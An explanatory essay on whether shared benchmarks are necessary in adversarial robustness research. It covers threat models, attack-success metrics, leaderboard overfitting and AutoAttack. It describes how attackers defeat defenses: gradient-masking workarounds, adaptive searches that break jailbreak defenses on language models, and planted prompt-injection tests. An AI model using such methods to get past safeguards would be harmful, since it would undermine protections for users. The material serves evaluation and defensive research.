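# Are standardized benchmarks necessary for cumulative progress in robustness research?

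## What a robustness benchmark is and what the dispute is about

Robustness research is the part of machine learning that studies whether a system keeps working as intended when someone attacks it. A researcher typically proposes a defense (a model, training method or filter that should withstand attacks) and reports how well it held up in a test. A robustness benchmark is a shared test that different groups run in the same way so that they can compare results. Many machine learning researchers hold that without shared tests, findings do not build on one another, because researchers each measure success in their own way. Critics, many of them from computer security, reply that real attackers do not follow a published procedure, and that defenses that pass a standardized test often fail once someone seriously tries to break them.

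### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda that an image classifier called GoogLeNet had labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, each in the direction that would most increase the classifier's error. GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon, though the two images look the same to a person. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

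One version of the problem in language models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developers want it to refuse. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) created a harmless version by training models never to produce the word "purple" and then searching for inputs that made them produce it anyway.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection someone else hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user. In a harmless example, a line planted in a document makes the model print a fixed phrase instead of the summary the user wanted. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this type in *The Attacker Moves Second*, counting the attack as successful if the phrase appeared in place of the proper answer.

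### Threat models and scores

Whether a defense "works" depends on what the attacker can do. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For example, an image classifier's threat model might be that the attacker wants any wrong label, knows the whole model, and may change each pixel value by no more than a set amount. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can properly test the defender's claim. If no limits were stated, an attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, and a defender could dismiss every successful attack as out of bounds. Researchers conventionally also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. This assumption, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle, rules out defenses that hold only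 as long as their design stays secret.

With a threat model in place, success has an exact definition. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, and *f* a classifier that gives each possible class *c* a score and picks the class with the highest. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define a successful perturbation as a change δ for which

$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

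The first condition means that the classifier picks a wrong class, and the second means that the change belongs to Δ, the set of changes the threat model permits. Δ usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a limit ε, which researchers keep small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every change in Δ.

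Language models produce open-ended text that can't be checked against a list of correct labels, so researchers usually measure how often attacks succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that a judge, which can be a person, rule or model, counts as achieved. In the purple experiment, a rule that checks for the word "purple" is enough. No such rule exists for actual harm. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the same attacks can have very different ASRs depending on the judge and on how many tries the attacker gets.

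### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The difficult part of the definition of robust accuracy is "every change". CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small test images, stores each image as 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A common limit lets the attacker move each number up or down by as many as eight steps out of 255. Each number can then take up to 17 values, which gives up to about 10<sup>3780</sup> versions of a single image.

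Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that, for one way of measuring the size of a change, even a good approximation to the smallest successful change cannot be computed in reasonable time unless P = NP. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports exact answers for two small networks, with either a proof of robustness or a counterexample for every test image, but the method does not scale to large models.

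So researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches Δ for a change that works. Its two possible outcomes carry very different weight. If the search finds such a change, the input is not robust, and the matter is closed. If the search finds nothing, the input may be robust or the search may have missed. An attack that succeeds on a share *E* of the inputs therefore shows that at most 1 − *E* of them are robust, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) puts it. Proof-based methods, known as certification, limit the figure from the other side:

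$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack} .$$

Certified figures often fall far below the truth, and for most models the number in print is the one on the right.

This makes robustness testing different from ordinary testing. Error on a fresh set of test images can come out too high or too low, and more images bring it closer to the truth. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that error under attack always understates the worst case. Only a stronger attack reduces this bias, however many images are added. Stronger attacks generally take more computing time, a trade-off that *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) tries to ease.

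Testing with a weak attack makes a defense look stronger than it is, and can also rank defenses in the wrong order. Uesato and colleagues re-tested several published defenses under matched conditions. On CIFAR-10, a defense called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, while adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, kept 47%. Stronger attacks reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10% but barely changed that of adversarial training, so the ranking reversed. The accuracy of a defense for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, fell from 75% to zero under stronger attacks.

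The same reasoning applies to text. Kim and colleagues state that a defense's success rate under any one attack is only an upper bound on its strength. For text, this bound also depends on the judge being right, a condition that hardly matters for images. If the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the measured ASR can exceed the true figure, and then the bound no longer holds.

### Fixed attack sets, fixed attack procedures and adaptive attacks

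Researchers use "fixed attack" for two different things, which causes much confusion. A fixed attack set is a collection of attack inputs written in advance that testers replay unchanged against every system. A fixed attack procedure is an algorithm with preset settings that computes new attack inputs for each system. The main example is AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against one particular defense.

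| Kind of attack | The same for every defense | New for each defense |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | The attack inputs | Nothing |
| Fixed attack procedure | The algorithm and its settings | The attack inputs |
| Adaptive attack | The threat model | The method or its settings, and the attack inputs |

The purple experiment shows how far results on a fixed attack set can diverge from results on attacks searched for anew against each model. Kim and colleagues used an automated search to generate attack strings, trained three models to resist some of them, and tested the models on others from the same search. All three models blocked 100% of this fixed set, which dated from before the retraining. When the researchers reran the search against the retrained models, the share of blocked attacks fell to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%.

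In the second run, the search needed longer strings and over four times as many steps on one model, and it failed on another until the researchers changed how it presented its prompts. These changes made the attack adaptive. If they had run the same algorithm as a fixed attack procedure, with its earlier settings, it would probably have given these defenses much better scores than they deserved.

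### The parts of a benchmark

A full benchmark has six parts. The purple experiment, though nobody set it up as a public benchmark, supplies four of them:

1. A threat model. The attacker can inspect the whole model and wants one word out of it.
2. Test inputs. There are 285 held-out questions that invite the word "purple".
3. An attack. Here it is the automated search, or the stock of strings it produced.
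4. A judge or metric. The judge is a rule that looks for the word, and the metric is the share of attempts in which it does not appear.
5. A leaderboard, which is a public ranking that grows as groups submit new defenses.
6. A rule for revision, which settles who may change the test and on what grounds. Croce and colleagues, for instance, undertake to replace AutoAttack if another standardized attack consistently beats it at similar cost.

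A benchmark can keep some of these parts fixed and leave others open. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, a benchmark for language models that accepts any jailbreaking attack, including adaptive ones, and compares them all by the same metrics. An argument against fixed attacks is therefore not necessarily an argument against standard benchmarks, although people often make both.

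### What the case for standards claims

The case for standard benchmarks contains several claims that need separate evidence. One is that standards make results reproducible, so that a second group can repeat a test and get the same answer. Reproducibility does need improving. Carlini and colleagues report that in one large re-examination of published defenses, the analysts spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than attacking them. But they recommended that researchers release code and trained models, which doesn't require agreeing on a common attack.

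Another claim is that standards stop authors from choosing tests that make their own work look good. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list ways a test can be too weak: mismatched models, unverified attack code, and unequal computing budgets. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, observe that most early image defenses failed under later evaluation, often against standard attacks that already existed when the defenses appeared. A compulsory test might have caught such failures when the defenses were first proposed.

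The remaining claim is that standards make progress measurable. If every defense since 2020 has been tested against the same attack under the same threat model, a rise in the best score may reflect real improvement. If the attacks or threat models differ, a higher score may only reflect an easier test.

Supporters also differ in how much they claim. Croce and colleagues call a standardized benchmark useful for showing which training ideas succeed. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) goes further and calls such benchmarks "essential for measuring progress". Schwinn and colleagues write that meaningful progress on language models "requires" simpler, reproducible and more measurable objectives, but they present leaderboards and standard benchmarks only as a practical way to encourage good habits. A reader could agree that progress requires such objectives and still doubt that a shared benchmark is the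 only way to meet them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities, and that comparable quantities and valid measurement are together sufficient. Ranking defenses therefore requires comparability. Whether comparability requires a standing public benchmark is a separate question, since Uesato and colleagues tested several defenses under matched conditions within a single paper. Some conclusions don't require comparability. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defenses while conceding that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses. Even so, one successful attack within a defense's stated threat model is enough to refute a claim that the defense is completely robust, regardless of the results for the others.

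Hardly anyone claims that benchmarks are sufficient. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on theirs does not guarantee safety in real use. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", but they are describing what a defense must do to be credible, not what a research field needs in order to advance. A field might need benchmarks even if passing one proves little about any single defense. A line of robustness work that built on itself without a shared benchmark would therefore be evidence against necessity. If a benchmark existed and its results failed to accumulate, that would show only that benchmarks are not sufficient.

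### The objections

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, take both sides of the dispute. They complain that results are "routinely incomparable" because reliable benchmarks are lacking, and they call for standardized ones. They add that a defense must also withstand unforeseen attacks, so its inventors should try to break it themselves.

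Critics of standard benchmarks make that second point in three ways. They argue that defenses come to fit the test, because researchers who compete on a score end up improving the score rather than the robustness it is meant to measure. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it. Critics also argue that attacks become outdated, because inputs that worked against older models may reveal little about a new one, and that good scores create false confidence, because readers mistake an upper bound on robustness for a guarantee.

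The objections apply more strongly to some designs than to others. Staleness affects a fixed attack set most, because a fixed attack procedure at least computes new inputs for each model. Researchers can fit a defense to either the set or the procedure. Even an adaptive attack can create false confidence if the attacker gave up too soon.

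## How shared tests made results add up elsewhere in machine learning

Robustness researchers who call for standard benchmarks have one main argument, which is that shared tests worked in the rest of machine learning. Speech recognition, machine translation and image classification all improved steadily once researchers agreed on common data and a common score, and supporters expect the same for defenses. The outcome depends on why shared tests worked in those fields and whether those reasons still hold when someone is trying to make the system fail.

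### The common task method

Mark Liberman, a computational linguist, calls the arrangement the common task method. It has four steps:

1. An organizer publishes training data, which are examples with the correct answers attached.
2. The organizer sets further examples aside as test data and keeps their answers secret.
3. Competitors build systems from the training data and submit them, or submit their answers to the test questions. A program scores every entry in the same way.
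4. The scores go into a public ranking. Anyone may enter, and anyone may enter again with an improved version.

Shared tests began as a way for funders to tell whether research was making progress. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American work on machine translation and concluded that impressive theories were hiding poor results. His review nearly ended US funding for machine translation for decades. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded other language research without requiring set results, an arrangement that one veteran interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) called "patient money". Researchers presented small demonstrations, and their colleagues judged them by eye. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes AI in this period as a field of rival camps whose projects fell short of their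 early promise, until funders pulled back in the 1980s.

From the mid-1980s DARPA tied its funding for speech recognition to shared tests. It paid for shared speech recordings, NIST held back the test data and did the scoring, and teams competed on word error rate, which is roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. DARPA could then see whether systems were improving without taking a position on linguistic theory. The tasks also became harder over time, moving from people reading aloud in a laboratory to news broadcasts, conversations and meetings, according to NIST's record of its speech evaluations. Liberman says that error rates typically fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, mostly through many small improvements. He also says that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

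The ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, is the best-known shared test in image classification. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won it with a breakthrough error rate. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes that result as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and very large numbers of parameters.

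### Why shared tests might speed a field up

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, gives the fullest argument that this arrangement caused the progress. He attributes the progress to three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on challenges with a fixed metric and a public leaderboard. He then asks what a field loses when it has only two of the three.

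| Missing practice | What researchers cannot do | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Test on a common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Shared code | Build on one another's methods | The Netflix prize for predicting film ratings |
| Challenges | Work towards one defined task | Exploratory data analysis |

The last row matters most for the question of necessity because it describes a field without benchmarks. Such a field can still be reproducible. In 1990, for example, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout set out to publish results that anyone could regenerate from a CD-ROM, without a contest. But on Donoho's account, a field without benchmarks lacks a single number that many people care about improving. Researchers can use such a number to see at once whether a change helped, and rivals have a reason to rerun the work and adjust it. Fewer people contribute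 without it, and those who do lose energy because they are unsure what each reported result means.

He believes that machine learning could not have advanced as it did within a decade without shared tests. But computing power and private investment also rose enormously in those years, as he describes, and could also explain the progress. He makes a stronger case for how shared tests help than for how much of the progress they explain.

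Donoho also warns against crediting challenges alone for progress. When entrants keep their code private, other researchers can't learn what made the winner better, and in a close contest the winning method may be a set of random tweaks that happened to score well. Competitions produce lasting knowledge only if other researchers can inspect the entries and reuse what works.

### How a leaderboard can go wrong

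Statistics textbooks advise researchers to use test data once. The reason lies in a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose researchers fix *k* models before they see any scores, and test them all on *n* examples drawn at random. The probability that any measured error rate is off by more than ε is then at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n} .$$

For a thousand models and 10,000 test images, the chance that even one score is off by more than three percentage points is about 1 in 33,000. But this holds only if nobody used earlier scores to choose a model. Competitors do use them, keeping the changes that raised their score and dropping the rest, so some of the changes they keep fit chance features of that particular test set.

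*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a competitor can climb a leaderboard without knowing anything about the task. In a contest with yes-or-no answers, the competitor submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that happen to score better than half, and submits their majority vote. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After *k* submissions, the vote's error on the *n* answers behind the leaderboard is below one half by an amount on the order of √(*k*/*n*), but the vote is still no better than chance on any other data.

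Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what competitors can learn from the leaderboard. It keeps a record of the best score so far. If a new entry beats the record by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it simply repeats the old record, so the competitor can't tell a slightly better entry from a much worse one. Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, the record can improve only a limited number of times, and little information about the hidden answers leaks out. With a suitable margin, the error in the published record is, with high probability, at most on the order of

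$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3} .$$

With 4,000 hidden answers, increasing submissions from 10 to 1,000 makes √(*k*/*n*) ten times larger but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%. However, the Ladder does not provide accurate scores for entries that did not set a record.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own margin with a statistical test. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The resulting rankings nearly matched Kaggle's, and the few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant. The contest had little overfitting to begin with.

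### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers put the entire test sets of the most popular benchmarks online, including the answers. More than 15,000 papers report results on one of these benchmarks, CIFAR-10, so if reuse makes a test set unreliable, the effect should be visible there.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether models had adapted to the existing test sets by building new ones that no model could have adapted to. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that its creators had used, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done originally. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals, and hired online workers to pick out images that matched each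 category. They then used both the old and new sets to test models from about a decade of research.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error with this many images is around one point, so chance can't explain the gaps. But the ranking of the models barely changed.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
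|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: top model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: a 110-layer network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Later models' advantage over earlier ones grew on new test images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test set with about 1.1. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test sets, the advantage would have shrunk, because later models would owe more of their scores to that fitting.

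The more likely cause of the drop is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the ImageNet test that differed only in how often the hired workers had matched the images to their categories. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version with the lowest agreement and rose by 2.1 points on the version with the highest. That 14-point difference is about as large as the range of scores among the neural networks that came after AlexNet. Reuse of the original test could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, a form of overfitting that would not change the ranking or the trend.

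CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are only two datasets, both of images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle randomly splits each competition's test data into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, used once to decide the winner. A model that had adapted to the public part should do worse on the private part.

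Reusing test data generally did not inflate scores. In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, public and private scores matched closely, even in one with more than 35,000 submissions. In the largest contests, the two scores differed by about one point at most for the best tenth of entries. Five competitions had larger gaps. In the worst of them, the organizers had not properly randomized the data split. The others had very small test sets or, in one case, thousands of brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum and conclude that differences between the test data and the data a model is later used on may be a bigger problem than reuse.

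It is less clear why reuse did so little harm. Competitors who care only about clearly beating their previous best behave much as they would under the Ladder. Most of them also train similar models in similar ways, which may make it unlikely that they find one that fits the test set by accident. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour one explanation over the other.

### Rankings last longer than scores

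Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, draws the general lesson from such results that benchmarks reliably rank models, but their scores do not carry over to other data. A summary of the argument, published under the same title by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives an extreme case. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, meant to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

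A more sceptical paper, *Position* (2026), calls benchmark conclusions fragile, because the choice of test set often determines which model ranks first and random variation between training runs can exceed the reported gain. The table above helps reconcile the two views. The ImageNet models that changed places had started 0.4 points apart, well within the margin of error, while AlexNet stayed 64th. Small differences often disappear when the test set changes, while large ones tend to remain. When a field advances by fractions of a point, researchers need many such gains before they can be sure of progress.

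Even the rankings are less reliable for language models. These models train on huge collections of web text, so nobody outside the developer can be sure how much test-like material a model has already seen. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can then change the order at the top. Hardt's evidence for stable rankings comes mainly from the earlier period, when everyone trained on the same data for a single task.

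### The cost of a single score

Stable rankings are useful only if they rank models by a quality that matters. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks narrowed AI research to an "epistemic monoculture". In most sciences, colleagues weigh a result over years for its accuracy, simplicity, cost and explanatory power. Benchmarks replaced that slow process with one immediate measure, predictive accuracy. Deep learning did best on this measure because its accuracy rises with more data and computing power. Other lines of research faded, even where they had advantages such as being easier to explain.

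Career incentives reinforce the effect. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best published score on a relevant benchmark. A new idea seldom does so in its first version. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes a passage from Koch and Peterson explaining that the safest choice is then to make small improvements to methods that already work.

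Defenders of benchmarks answer that a better score can win acceptance for a neglected approach when a better theory might not, and that deep learning was once such an approach. Before 2012, most machine learning researchers considered it impractical and theoretically inelegant. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark everyone understood, and that without such a benchmark, acceptance might have come many years later or not at all.

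This reply shows that a benchmark can let a new approach in, but not that the next one will get the same chance, now that a newcomer must beat methods with a decade of investment behind them. Even Donoho, an enthusiast for challenges, points to research showing that a more explainable and far cheaper design could have matched AlexNet's gain. He thinks that if someone had entered it in 2012, the money and attention might have gone to it instead. Koch and Peterson accept that AI's most dramatic progress came after the turn to benchmarks and largely because of it. Both sides agree that shared tests speed up progress, but they disagree about how much variety a field should give up for that speed.

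### Where the comparison with robustness breaks down

All the reassuring evidence above assumes that the test data are not chosen in response to the model. Blum and Hardt's guarantee requires test examples drawn independently from one fixed source. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs and tested every classifier on the same ones, which nobody had picked to fool any particular classifier. An attacker, by contrast, studies one model and picks inputs on which it fails.

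The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Let *R*\*(*f*) be the share of all inputs, including those outside the test set, on which some permitted change makes the model *f* fail. Let *R*<sub>A</sub>(*f*) be the share on which a particular attack A finds such a change, and let *R̂*<sub>A</sub>(*f*) be the same share measured on the test set. The amount by which a benchmark understates a model's weakness then splits into two parts:

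$$R^{*}(f) - \hat{R}_A(f) \;=\; \underbrace{R^{*}(f) - R_A(f)}_{\text{what the attack misses}} \;+\; \underbrace{R_A(f) - \hat{R}_A(f)}_{\text{error from the choice of test images}} .$$

The research on reused test sets concerns the second part, and much of it carries over to robustness. With a fixed attack procedure, each test image yields a pass or a fail, as in ordinary classification. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies under the same conditions as before, and an organizer could run the Ladder on the results. It is reasonable to expect that defenses would keep roughly the same order if someone rebuilt the test set and reran the same attack.

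None of this limits the first part, which can be tiny for one defense and huge for another. PixelDefend, for example, lost its lead over adversarial training under stronger attacks. Its robustness as measured with the original attack had been at least 65 percentage points too high, while the figure for adversarial training had been almost correct. Repeating that attack on new images would probably have given the same wrong ranking.

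Another limitation of the Ladder is that it restricts only what competitors can learn about the test. A defense is at risk from what attackers can learn about the model, and researchers usually assume that attackers know everything about it.

Accuracy on fresh images and resistance to attack are also separate properties. Recht and colleagues tested a standard adversarially trained model on their new, slightly harder CIFAR-10 images, and it lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary model with the same original score would have.

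Robustness researchers can reasonably hope for the benefits that Donoho describes, such as shared code and a common target, because these don't depend on how test inputs are produced. But to trust a ranking of defenses, they also need an attack that misses only a little of each defense's weakness, and about the same amount for each. A larger or fresher test set can't provide such an attack.

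## How AutoAttack and RobustBench hold every defense to the same attack

AutoAttack is the best-known attempt to build an attack that finds nearly all of any image classifier's weaknesses. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen released it in 2020, and the RobustBench leaderboard, launched later that year, runs it against every entry. Before that, researchers who proposed a defense usually chose and configured the attacks and reported the results themselves. The case for a common attack is largely that those tests were unreliable.

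### Defenses that hide their gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the classifier's error would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current version of the image.
2. Move every pixel value a small distance in the direction that raises the error.
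3. Pull any value that has moved by more than the limit ε back to the limit.

A defense can make gradient-based attacks such as PGD fail without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. For instance, if the defense rounds pixel values, the error changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how common the problem was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They re-tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed good results against an attacker who knows the whole model, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had set.

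| What masks the gradient | How Athalye and colleagues got round it |
|---|---|
| A step with no useful gradient, such as rounding | Run the step as usual, but compute the gradient from a smooth approximation of it |
| Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long loop of computation, in which the gradient vanishes or explodes | Restate the problem so that the search avoids the loop |

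Some of the original tests had been weak for avoidable reasons. One defense resized and padded each image at random. The paper introducing it reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack that used a small set of fixed patterns, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random patterns and reduced accuracy to zero. The original test of another defense, which randomly switches off parts of the network, used a single gradient step.

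Thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, shows how much a weak test can overstate robustness. The paper that introduced it reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. The new attack reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept on its own, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker. Of the nine defenses, only two did not rely on masked gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training.

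### Why researchers overrate their own defenses

Researchers who test their own defense have an incentive to use a weak attack, because a stronger one lowers the robustness score they can publish. They can also use a weak attack unintentionally. Carlini and colleagues point out that mistakes in an attack are very hard to notice, and someone who has spent months on a defense will readily take a failed attack as a sign that the defense works.

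They advise researchers to try as hard as possible to break their own defense once it is finished. They also list signs that an attack isn't working properly, such as an attack that ignores gradients beating one that uses them, or an attacker succeeding less often when allowed to change the image more. But they warn researchers not to follow the list blindly, since a useless defense could pass every check on it. Running well-known attacks with their default settings isn't enough either, because people tuned those settings against earlier defenses.

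*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 recent defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them, even though almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The developers of 12 defenses confirmed the results.

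Tramèr and colleagues picked these 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result does not mean that every defense of the period would have failed. But they settled on the list before attacking and reported every case. "Got past" also covers a range of outcomes, since some defenses lost all their accuracy while others only did worse than originally reported.

One partial failure is instructive because the defense's developers "seemed to have done everything right". The defense has a separate detector for each class and rejects an image if the predicted class's detector flags it. The developers' own attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, although only one detector matters for each image. This wasted much of the small change an attacker is allowed to make to the image. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, accuracy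 fell from 30% to 11%.

These results support both sides of the dispute. The researchers who proposed the 13 defenses knew they should try to break their own work, and nearly all of them had tried. The tools that would have worked were already in the literature. That they still missed the failures is a strong argument for having someone else run the test. But the outsiders who exposed the failures used custom attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all 13. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can fully evaluate a defense. Their reason is an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust.

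### DEEPSEC, a common test that misled

A common test can also be worse than none. In 2019 Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a single platform for running many attacks against many defenses. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) found flaws in almost every part of it.

DEEPSEC's most basic problem was that it tested every defense with the same set of attacks, computed on an undefended model. It also judged each defense by its average result across attacks, although an attacker can use whichever one works best. Adding a weak attack raises that average without making the defense any safer. DEEPSEC even averaged across threat models, so the result doesn't describe any possible attacker.

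The code also had errors. Carlini checked four of the attacks and one of the defenses and found a significant flaw in each. For one simple attack, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4%, while his own version reached 66% on the same model. In one set of results, an attacker who could make larger changes did worse than one limited to smaller changes. DEEPSEC also ranked a weak form of adversarial training above a much stronger one, contradicting earlier work.

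DEEPSEC standardized its tests by running every defense through the same software, but its comparisons were still wrong. An error in a common platform misleads people about all the defenses at once, rather than about the one defense in a team's private test. Carlini adds that readers give surveys of this kind extra weight.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) noticed that even papers that tried to follow the published advice often failed to test their defenses properly. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works on each new defense without adjustment. AutoAttack, their attempt to provide one, runs four attacks in a fixed order.

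The first attack, Auto-PGD, is a version of PGD. Ordinary PGD moves a fixed distance at each step, and its results depend heavily on the distance the tester picks. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the error, or if it has gone a whole interval at one step size without improving on its best result. The search therefore starts broad and becomes finer. Auto-PGD measures the error by cross-entropy, the usual measure in training classifiers.

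Cross-entropy has a weakness that the second attack avoids. Multiplying all of a classifier's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the classifier's confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different measure, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

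Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the score for class *i*, *y* is the correct class, and *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the measure unchanged. The measure is positive only when the classifier is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn, starting from those with the highest scores. Changing the measure can greatly affect the result. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.5% accuracy under the first attack alone and 0% under the second.

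The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes any error, rather than the largest error within the limit. It succeeds if the change it finds is within the limit. It also targets nine wrong classes. Although it uses gradients, it often works on models that mask them.

The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, checks the resulting scores, and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. It may query the classifier up to 5,000 times per image.

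Croce and Hein fixed all the remaining settings for every model and dataset, such as 100 steps for each run of the first three attacks. A tester supplies only the model, the images and the threat model, and so cannot pick weak settings, whether by accident or on purpose. AutoAttack still computes new attack inputs for each model, which DEEPSEC did not do, and adjusts the step size based on the progress of each search. It takes about as much computation as the average evaluation in the papers that Croce and Hein re-tested.

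### A worked example with 100 images

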